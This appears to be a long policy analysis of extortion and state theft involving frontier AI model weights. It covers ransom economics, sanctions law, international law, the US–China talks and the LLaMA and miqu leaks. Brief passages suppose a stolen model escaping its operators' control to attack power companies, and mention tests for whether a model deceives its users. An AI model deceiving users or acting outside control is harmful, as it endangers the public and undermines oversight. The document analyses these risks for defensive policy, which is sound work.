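In an ordinary ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and sell the key, and the victim soon finds out whether the key works. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes ENCFORGE, ransomware that encrypts model weights and training data. An owner without a backup may have to rebuild the model, which the security firm Sysdig estimates costs $75,000 to $500,000.

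When thieves only copy the weights, the developer still has them, so paying a ransom gets it only a promise of silence or deletion that it can never check. If nothing has leaked after six months, the group may have deleted the files or may not have found a buyer yet.

The developer and the public have different interests in whether a ransom is paid. A leak would embarrass the developer and end the weights' protection as a trade secret, so the developer might pay to keep a theft hidden even when it endangers nobody. But the developer would bear only part of the harm if strangers used the model for attacks, so it might refuse to pay even when publication would be very dangerous. This gives a government a reason to want a say in whether the developer pays.

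### Evidence on promises to delete

In February 2024 British police, the FBI and partners from nine other countries took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups. The National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting worlds most harmful ransomware group* reports that some of the data found there belonged to victims who had paid a ransom. *LockBit Locked down*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains that LockBit had promised to delete such data but kept it on its own servers or on file-sharing sites.

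A gang that lives on ransoms has a reason not to publish files it keeps after being paid, because future victims won't pay if it leaks them anyway. But gangs break up, and former members may not feel bound by the gang's promise.

Paying a ransom seems not to have ended the demands after a February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid $22 million in bitcoin to a group called ALPHV. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept the money instead of sharing it with the partner who had carried out the attack, and then shut the group down. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to have the data and demanded another ransom.

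PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid a ransom after thieves stole records on tens of millions of students and teachers in December 2024. The thieves had demanded about $2.85 million, and PowerSchool received a video that appeared to show them deleting the data. In May 2025 somebody used the same data to demand money from individual school districts.

These cases don't show how often thieves break their promises. Victims whose files never resurface have little reason to talk about it, so broken promises are easier to find. But at Change Healthcare and PowerSchool, new extortion demands came within about five months of the theft. A stolen frontier model would probably still be more capable at that point than any model the public could lawfully download.

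### Whether refusing to pay reduces attacks

Fewer than 30% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record, and total payments fell for the second year running, to about $820 million. These estimates come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and appear in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Criminals can also go unpaid after negotiating with victims, as 39 of 119 LockBit partners apparently did, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

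It is less clear that refusing to pay reduces attacks. While payments were falling, a record 43% of British companies suffered a cyber attack in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), though that figure isn't limited to ransomware. At a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, some participants doubted that a British ban on payments would reduce attacks much. They said that most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total.

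Both objections are weaker for frontier weights. Few companies have them and many of those are American, so a US ban would cover a large share of the possible victims. A thief has also probably chosen the target deliberately. But a ban on ransom payments would not stop the thief from selling the weights to a foreign state instead.

Evidence on whether refusing ransom deters kidnapping is mixed. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in a 2016 article that terrorists' successes in negotiations had led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. A 2017 study by New America, a US think tank, found no evidence that the American and British governments' refusal to make concessions protected their citizens from kidnapping, and found that hostages from countries that refused fared much worse. Both findings could be right if ransoms encourage kidnapping in general but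 kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach. In that case, refusal deters kidnapping only if nearly everybody refuses, which would be easier to arrange among a handful of AI developers than among all the countries whose citizens travel.

### The rules on paying

The United States has no general ban on ransom payments. Officials considered one and decided against it, Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2023. But Americans may not pay anyone under blocking sanctions, which cover several ransomware groups and their leaders. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces this rule and explained how it applies in its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021).

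Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that didn't know, and had no reason to know, that the recipient was under sanctions. Insurers, banks and security firms that help with the payment face the same risk. Since extortionists rarely give their real names, a developer that pays one can hardly be sure it is acting legally. The developer can apply for a licence, but OFAC refuses such applications by default.

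A company can reduce its risk of a fine by reporting the attack quickly and fully. Under its ransomware advisory, OFAC treats a prompt report and continued cooperation as significant mitigating factors, and is then more likely to close the case with a private letter. But the advisory doesn't have the force of law, and it defines ransomware as software that blocks access to data, so a developer whose weights were only copied can't be certain of the same leniency. The ban on paying sanctioned people applies in either case, because it covers transactions of every kind.

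Britain plans to go further and ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power stations. The government announced the plan on 3 December 2026 but has set no start date. It intends to introduce the ban through the National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet law. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that the ban is expected to cover theft without encryption, the kind of extortion a developer would face.

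Most AI developers would probably fall outside the British ban because they are private companies. Medium and large businesses would have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment, but could still pay. In July 2025 the UK government proposed that such businesses tell officials before paying, so that officials could warn them about sanctions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the December announcement doesn't mention this step. Without it, a developer could pay a ransom for its stolen weights and tell the government afterwards.

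North Carolina passed a law in 2021 that forbids its public bodies to pay attackers or communicate with them, although the British government calls its own ban the first of its kind. The North Carolina law applies to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, so it wouldn't cover copied weights.

The *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023) adds little for private developers. In it, more than 40 governments in the Counter Ransomware Initiative agreed that institutions under their national authority shouldn't pay ransoms. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in the United States this would limit only the federal government, and that the pledge allows exceptions in emergencies.

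The other text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2133 (2014)*, "calls upon" states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions. This is only an appeal, but the resolution also reaffirms an earlier binding decision that states must prohibit anyone in their territory from making funds available to terrorists. A VOA editorial put the ransoms that terrorist groups had collected over the previous ten years at well over $120 million. Most thieves of weights would not be terrorists, but if a terrorist group did steal weights, the reference to political concessions would matter because the group might ask for a prisoner's release instead of money.

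### From the first message to a decision

The developer should first check that the group has the weights, using the test described earlier on random blocks of the file. The test takes hours at most, and if the group fails it, the developer can ignore the deadline. The developer also needs to find out which model the group has, because a model that is about to become obsolete doesn't justify much of a response.

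It should report the demand to the police the same day, without waiting for the result. OFAC says investigators need technical details of the attack, the demand and the payment instructions. Officials can then compare the payment address and the group's known aliases with the sanctions list.

One person should do all the talking, or the group will play the developer and the government off against each other. A professional negotiator hired by the developer and advised by the police is probably the best choice, because the developer has the money and an official who discussed a price would suggest that the government approved of paying. The general rules for contact still apply, including the end date and the statement that talks give the group no rights. The developer should not tell the negotiator the most it would pay, so that the negotiator can't reveal it by accident.

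Talks can be useful even if the developer has already decided not to pay. Each extra day gives it time to find out how the thief got in, send the files' hashes to hosting platforms and, if the model is good at hacking, help software makers fix the flaws the model can find. Every reply from the group may reveal a server, a working pattern or a second member. The negotiator can ask for repeated proof and question the details of the supposed deletion, since a buyer would naturally ask about both. Stalling is risky because a group that realises what is happening may publish the weights early, so the developer should prepare the most urgent defences first.

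If the developer refuses to pay, it should delay its refusal as long as it can and avoid taunting the group. If the authorities permit a payment, investigators should be ready to trace the money as soon as it is sent. After Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in 2021, the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of it. But a group that loses its ransom could still have the weights, and may publish them in revenge.

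### When a payment could lower expected harm

The earlier calculation for contact can be extended to payments. H is again the expected harm to the public from a theft, D the developer's loss and n the number of extra thefts. Let k be the chance that the group keeps its promise and so prevents the harm, R the ransom, and d the chance that each payment leads to another demand for the same amount. If the developer pays every time, it can expect to pay R / (1 − d) in total. A payment lowers the total expected cost if:

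k × H − R / (1 − d) > n × (H + D)

This example uses the same figures as for contact, $200 million for H and $100 million for D. If the group asks for $10 million and there is a 50% chance of another demand after each payment, the developer can expect to pay $20 million in total. A 30% chance that the group keeps its promise is worth $60 million, which leaves a net benefit of $40 million. Paying is worse than refusing if it causes more than 0.13 extra thefts, or about one for every seven or eight payments.

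| Chance that the group keeps its promise | Chance of another demand after each payment | Benefit before counting new thefts | Break-even number of extra thefts per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $80 million | 0.27, or about one for every four |
| 30% | 50% | $40 million | 0.13, or about one for every seven or eight |
| 30% | 80% | $10 million | 0.03, or one for every thirty |
| 10% | 50% | None | 0 |

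All these figures are invented, but some conclusions don't depend on them much. The calculation counts the ransom only as money lost, which makes paying look better than it may be, because the group may spend the money on more attacks. The limit on extra thefts is so low that a payment could easily prompt more than that if many groups heard about it.

As with contact, high stakes favour paying only if this model is far more dangerous than those that later thieves would take. Suppose the model helps so much with biological weapons that publishing it would cause an expected $20 billion of harm, while later thefts would still cause $300 million each. If paying has a 30% chance of preventing publication, it avoids $6 billion of expected harm, and would be justified if it led to fewer than about 20 extra thefts. But thieves who heard about the payment would look for equally dangerous models. If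 each new theft also caused an expected $20 billion of harm, the limit would fall to about 0.3 extra thefts.

### A full ban and the case for exceptions

If governments banned ransom payments without exception, thieves would know in advance that the developer can't pay, and would have no reason to steal weights for ransom. An exception for extreme danger would weaken this effect, because a group could try to trigger it by stealing the most dangerous model it can reach and exaggerating what the model can do. A ban would also prevent a frightened company from spending millions on a promise that nobody can check.

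In the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% of respondents favoured the proposed British ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on them. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and their expectations aren't evidence that the ban will work. According to Eastern Eye, Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, told the BBC that a ban would have to be much broader to stop the attacks.

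James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that a ban on ransom payments could criminalise victims who pay out of desperation. For stolen weights, the greater danger is probably that a developer planning to pay illegally won't call the police, so the government loses its best chance of finding the files early.

Several respondents to the British consultation wanted exemptions where refusal would have severe consequences, and Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* reports calls for narrow exceptions covering national security and threats to life. The case for an exemption is easy to see when a group is about to publish a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Paying might save many lives even if it had only a small chance of preventing publication, and few ministers would refuse to pay because of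 a ban. But if everyone expects the government to break the ban in an emergency, it won't deter thieves who plan to create one.

It seems better to ban payments for stolen weights but let a senior minister license exceptions, with a strong presumption of refusal like OFAC's. Before granting a licence, the minister should have test results from before the theft that show the model is dangerous, and advice from the police that they can't reach the copies in time. The minister should also have some reason to believe that the group demanding payment controls every copy and has kept its word to earlier victims. These conditions will rarely all be met, and an anonymous group with no history can't meet the last one.

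Even then, the government should assume that paying only delays publication, and use the delay to prepare, for example by asking DNA synthesis companies to tighten their checks on customers. It may also get more for the same money by offering it to a member of the group who can lead the police to the files. The United States has offered up to $10 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of LockBit's leader, as much as the ransom in the example above.

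## Dealing with a government that holds the weights

A foreign government may buy stolen weights from an extortion group or steal them itself. Most of the measures described so far would then have little effect. No criminal court can try a state, and immunity protects it from most lawsuits. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American claimed that Ethiopia had infected his home computer in Maryland with spyware. A US appeals court dismissed the claim because part of the alleged conduct took place abroad.

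A state also has little use for the official standing that a company might want from a meeting about stolen weights, because it already has embassies and usually a seat at the UN. But it can gain acceptance of its possession. Other governments might come to treat the possession as lawful, which would mean that nobody had a claim against the state over the weights. They might also get used to it without ever agreeing that it was lawful, as many did with India's nuclear weapons.

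The state will probably deny having the weights, which makes it hard to ask for their deletion. The denial may be easy to maintain, because the state can benefit from the weights without sharing them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that China could distil a stolen model into smaller ones for Chinese companies to sell. The original weights could then stay in a government building. Tests on a company's product would show at most that it was distilled from the stolen model, which the company could have done through ordinary customer accounts. But if the model was unreleased, outsiders had no accounts through which to query it, so traces of it in a Chinese product would be hard to explain innocently.

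### Whether copying weights breaks international law

Almost every country makes spying a crime, but no general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concludes that cyber espionage doesn't in itself violate international law, although the method used might. For example, hackers who wrecked a developer's servers while breaking in could violate the sovereignty of the country where the servers were located.

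The experts disagreed about the cases closest to a theft of weights. Most thought that an agent who enters a country without its consent and copies files there violates its sovereignty, but that copying the same files from abroad is never unlawful, however grave the loss. A few thought that some remote thefts, such as stealing nuclear launch codes, would be serious enough to be a violation. On the majority's view, whether it is lawful to take a frontier model could depend on whether the spy was in California or Shanghai, which is hard to justify when the result is the same.

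In *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018), Russell Buchan rejects the manual's starting point and argues that entering computers on another state's territory without permission violates that state's sovereignty. States do this constantly, but they hide or deny it instead of claiming a right to do it, so in his view the practice hasn't created an exception. Some governments hold similar views. France's defence ministry stated in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach French sovereignty, and the African Union took an even firmer position in 2024.

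Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can break. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that state practice doesn't support a general ban on operations in foreign networks. The United States has the most frontier models to lose, but an argument that stealing weights is unlawful would also apply to much of the extensive spying its own agencies do.

David Fidler, an American law professor, pointed out in 2013 that World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets within their own territory but don't clearly forbid them from spying abroad.

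An international court has at least once ordered a state not to use material it had taken. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and not to use them against Timor-Leste while the case lasted, and Australia returned them in 2015. A similar order would suit stolen weights quite well, because it limits their use before the court decides which side is right. But the case concerned a government's dealings with its lawyers, and both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China accepts in general.

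### Tying the theft to the state

Even if the theft was unlawful, the victim has to show that the holder state was responsible for it. Under the UN's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in 1986. It held that the United States wasn't responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contras, whom it had financed, trained and equipped, because it didn't have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

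A state that buys weights from independent hackers may therefore hold them without being responsible for the theft. It would become responsible if it acknowledged the theft and adopted it as its own, as Iran's government did with the students' occupation of the American embassy in 1979. A state that denies any part in the theft has not adopted it.

Intelligence findings can fall far short of showing that a government controlled a campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 80%, and awareness is much less than control. A government that knowingly lets a campaign continue might breach a duty not to let others use its territory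 to harm another state. But governments disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace, and it would apply only if the campaign violated the other state's rights.

### What countermeasures allow

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other to stop and make amends. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. The measure can't involve force or be meant as punishment. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the other state complies.

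For example, the victim state might hack the server that holds the stolen copy, encrypt the file, and hand over the key if the two sides settle. This would be reversible and fairly proportionate, but useless if there was another copy elsewhere. A state also takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it blamed the wrong state, or if tribunals side with the Tallinn majority and find that the theft wasn't unlawful, its countermeasures would themselves be unlawful.

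Most of a government's realistic responses to espionage are unfriendly but lawful, so it can usually act without resolving the dispute over whether espionage breaks international law. It may expel diplomats, refuse visas, cancel a visit or restrict exports, provided no treaty forbids it. It needs the law of countermeasures, which permits otherwise unlawful responses to another state's breach, mainly if it wants to hack back.

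### The 2015 commitment

The main precedent for negotiating with a state over stolen technology comes from the United States and China. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 with hacking a trade union and five American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and denied that the government or military had ever taken part in such theft. It also suspended a joint working group on cyber issues, and none of the officers has stood trial.

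In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers.

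Because the promise covered only future conduct, Xi could make it without withdrawing his government's claim that it had never stolen anything. The promise also did not cover ordinary espionage. In July 2015 the US government had disclosed that hackers believed to be Chinese had taken records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, the head of American intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and added that his own agencies would have done the same if given the chance.

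The best-known figures on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. The company tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 network intrusions by them, 182 in the United States. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

American officials later concluded that the theft had continued. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still using cyber intrusions against American businesses. That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security and belonged to a group that had hacked more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. Some of these intrusions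 may have served military purposes, which the agreement didn't cover.

### Why the intrusions fell

The commitment between Obama and Xi can't explain most of the steep fall, because FireEye dated the main decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two spoke. The indictments of May 2014 fit that date much better, and FireEye thought that public exposure and the threat of sanctions had also contributed.

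Changes inside China may have mattered just as much. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which gave officers good reason to stop hacking companies for private profit. At the end of 2015 the military moved much of its cyber work into a new Strategic Support Force. If this is the explanation, Xi promised Obama something he already wanted.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, largely on its customers' networks, and it described the remaining activity as more focused and calculated. A shift from easily detected military units to the more careful Ministry of State Security would have lowered FireEye's count even if the losses stayed the same. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the commitment.

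The pressure on China, its military reorganisation and better concealment could all have contributed, and the public data don't show how much each one did. Still, the order of events is some evidence that pressure helped. China offered talks when sanctions looked close, and the indictments didn't prevent an agreement 16 months later.

### China's replies in 2026

No government has publicly accused China of holding a stolen frontier model, so China's present position has to be inferred from its replies to accusations of distillation. In a cable dated 24 April 2026, the US State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies' "extraction and distillation" of American models, according to *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and mentioned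 that Washington had separately asked its diplomats to raise the matter with Beijing.

The Chinese embassy in Washington had already dismissed similar White House claims that week as "baseless allegations" and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. Mint's *After DeepSeek V4 launch, US accuses Chinese AI labs* reported a fuller reply, in which the embassy called the accusations "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry".

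China would probably respond to an accusation over weights in much the same way. But its conduct in 2015 suggests that it could deny the accusation outright and still make a promise about its future conduct, as long as it didn't have to admit anything.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, which might help. The White House called the first a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside the one from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but says "AI" throughout. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*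 (2026). Evidently the two governments can agree on substance while each publishes its own wording, which would be useful if they ever had to describe a stolen model.

The published texts don't mention stolen weights. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he later described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

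In mid-November the public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted there, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

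Washington might be able to warn Beijing that a criminal gang had stolen a model that was good at hacking. This wouldn't work for a theft by China, because Washington would be warning the suspect. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The California and New York laws don't require developers to report a theft of weights until someone gets hurt, so Washington might have nothing to pass on.

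A state with a stolen model also has a reason to avoid the channel, because a warning could expose the theft. If Chinese researchers lost control of a stolen American model and it began attacking power companies, a useful warning would describe how the model behaved, and American engineers might recognise the model from that description. The two governments could reduce this problem by allowing warnings that do not name the model or its origin, and by agreeing not to use them as evidence of theft. The victim of the theft would give up some possible evidence, but without the agreement it would probably not receive the warning.

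The dialogue has met at least once. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) reported that those talks were held in New York on 20 September, five days before the White House announcement. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, but neither government is publicly known to have confirmed that it did. There are also no publicly known uses of the incident channel.

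### Protest or public accusation

| Option | What it implies about possession | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Keeps the objection alive | Low |
| Public accusation | Rejects possession openly, but can look hollow if nothing follows | Moderate |
| Reciprocal promise not to steal | Treats future theft as wrong and passes over existing copies | Low at first; higher if one side accuses the other of cheating |
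| Safety agreement that leaves out the theft | May make possession look normal | Lowest |
| Sabotage | Rejects possession, but makes secret attacks look normal | High |

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can lose a claim if its conduct shows that it has let the claim lapse. A private protest is enough to prevent this, and it lets the other government change course without public embarrassment. Just Security recommends telling Beijing directly what consequences it would face for continued distillation, and a protest over weights would likewise need to be backed by some consequence.

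Officials can also make demands that the holder could meet while still denying it has the model. They could say that any government with a copy should keep it off connected networks and give it to nobody else, and briefly warn about the model's most dangerous faults. The main drawback is that a protest will alert the holder that its theft has been noticed, and its security service will look for the source of that information. Officials should first consider which sources they might lose. They also can't count on the protest staying secret, since Reuters learned of the April message to Beijing from a cable sent to posts around the world.

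A public accusation warns other possible victims and lets allies respond together. The risk of escalation has seemed manageable so far. In 2026 Washington accused Chinese companies of distillation in April, July and September, but Trump and Xi still met three times that year. An accusation that the Chinese state itself was running a stolen frontier model would be much more serious. Trump might then face demands to act before China gained from the copy, and Beijing might expect an attack and hurry to use the model first.

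Accusing a state and then doing nothing could be worse than silence, because other governments would learn that they can keep stolen weights with few consequences. A government should therefore decide on its response before it goes public. If it has no response it is willing to carry out, a private protest protects its legal position as well as a public accusation would.

### A promise not to steal

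The United States and China could extend their 2015 promise to AI, but it covers only theft meant to help companies. In the worst case, a state would steal a model for its army, its spies or a government research programme, and it could still say that it had kept its word. A new promise would have to cover the theft of frontier weights for any purpose, and the United States would have to stop trying to steal Chinese models too. Its intelligence agencies might well object, because they could learn a great deal about a rival's military abilities from a copy of its best model.

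Compliance would also be much harder to observe than in 2015. FireEye had hundreds of intrusions to count, so a change in behaviour could show up as a trend. A state might need to steal only one model a year. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a rival is keeping the promise or breaking it. If it is cheating, it steals one model a year on average, and the victim notices 30% of thefts. After t years without a detected theft, the chance that the rival is keeping its promise is:

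P(honest | no theft seen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3t))

One year without a detected theft raises the officials' confidence from 50% to only 57%. Reaching 82% takes five such years, and by then the models would be long out of date. The inputs to this calculation are invented, but confidence will grow slowly whenever thefts are few and hard to detect.

The promise might still be worth having because the victim gives up little to get it and it gives later accusations a clear standard. After 2015 American officials could say that China had broken its word, which is a simpler complaint than a disputed breach of sovereignty. But a promise about future theft doesn't cover copies that a state already has, so the victim should say explicitly that it isn't giving up claims over them.

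### A safety agreement that leaves out the theft

Governments could instead agree on how to use powerful models, regardless of where anyone got them. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If both armies follow the rule Bessent described, it covers stolen models as well as home-made ones, and China doesn't have to admit to anything.

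This is probably the most useful kind of agreement with a state that denies possession, because it deals with the danger directly and is unlikely to provoke anyone. Its weakness is that silence about a known theft can make the theft look settled, especially if the two sides sign further agreements over several years. A non-prejudice clause covering "any claim about the origin of a model" would protect the victim without accusing the holder. The victim should also protest privately before signing, to put its objection on record.

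The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects needs more care. A method for detecting whether a model deceives its users helps a holder run a stolen copy safely, but it may also help the holder make the copy more useful. Officials can share general methods but withhold the developer's results for the stolen model.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also consider much harsher action in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI, because the rival could then disarm it. A threatened state would spy on the project, then secretly degrade it by tampering with training runs or hardware. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb them. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and propose to stabilise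 it by making the escalation steps clear and building data centres away from cities.

Sabotage has been proposed as a response to bids for dominance in AI, not as a punishment for theft, but stolen weights could help a state make such a bid. If the state used them to automate its own AI research, the victim might see sabotage as a way to regain its lead.

Several critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that nuclear deterrence is a questionable analogy because it threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires states to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at facilities that a rival can disperse and harden. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that AI progress has no clear point at which to act and that sabotage may only delay a project. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thought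 states might miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines or complete information, and that governments can improve both through talks.

The critics' objections are even stronger for stolen weights. A holder can keep copies on offline disks, so sabotage can't remove the model. It can only damage the computers that run the model, and no attacker will find every eight-chip server in China. Only a large cluster for further training or mass use is a realistic target.

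Sabotage is also harder to defend legally than the theft it responds to. Most of the Tallinn experts thought remote copying was lawful, but they regarded physical damage to another state's equipment as a violation of its sovereignty. Bombing a data centre would be a use of force, which the rules on countermeasures forbid. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within months. US prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers, who they said worked for the Iranian government, with attacking 46 American financial institutions between 2011 and 2013, although nobody has proved that the attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

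A government that wants to sabotage a holder's project should be able to justify the attack even if the holder had built the model itself. The project must be dangerous enough to justify the risk of war, because the theft adds too little to the case to justify attacking a project that isn't. Such an attack would also encourage China to sabotage American data centres, which are larger and easier to find.

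## Settling a case: amnesty, deletion and later permission

The only direct evidence of how a case of stolen or leaked weights ends comes from the leaks of two well-known models, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Nobody got the copies back in either case. There is no public record of a government offering an amnesty to holders of stolen frontier weights or ordering a holder to delete its copy, so the best evidence on those steps comes from gun amnesties, the law on stolen art, privacy orders and export settlements.

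### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A week later somebody posted the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop soon found the model easy to download through various torrents. Torrent users copy pieces of a file from one another, so no single host can take it down.

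Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta's agent claimed that most copies of the project infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in total. The user whose content GitHub had removed objected that copyright didn't protect it. GitHub restored the content, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

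Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the platform waits 10 to 14 days after a user objects to a takedown, then restores the content unless the copyright owner has gone to court. The model's developer has about two weeks to decide whether to sue over a copyright it may not have. A thief is less likely to object than a hobbyist, because US law requires the objector to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US court.

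In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, and what it had done since to track the model's use (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked for copies of any takedown notices. All their questions were about Meta's conduct, and they proposed nothing for the people who had the file. It would have been hard to propose anything, since they accepted that bad actors would always be able to get the model.

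Meta published its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. This gave people who had downloaded the leaked model a better one they could use lawfully, though it didn't excuse the earlier download. The leak may not have caused the change, because Meta already favoured open research and told reporters so again after the senators' letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. A developer that earns its money by keeping its models private couldn't easily do the same.

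### Mistral's "miqu"

In January 2024 the user Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the hosting platform Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. In early user tests, the model matched or beat Mistral's best open model, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

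Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The customer had received its copy lawfully, so the leak was an unauthorised transfer rather than a break-in. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped it find the source, though Mensch didn't say so.

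Posting as arthurmensch in *Might consider attribution*, Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but didn't demand a takedown. Many users took this as approval. They thanked Mistral for being relaxed, asked it to publish the original at full precision, and joked that the model needed a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked". One user objected that the model was stolen and that people were demanding more from a company that had already let it stay online.

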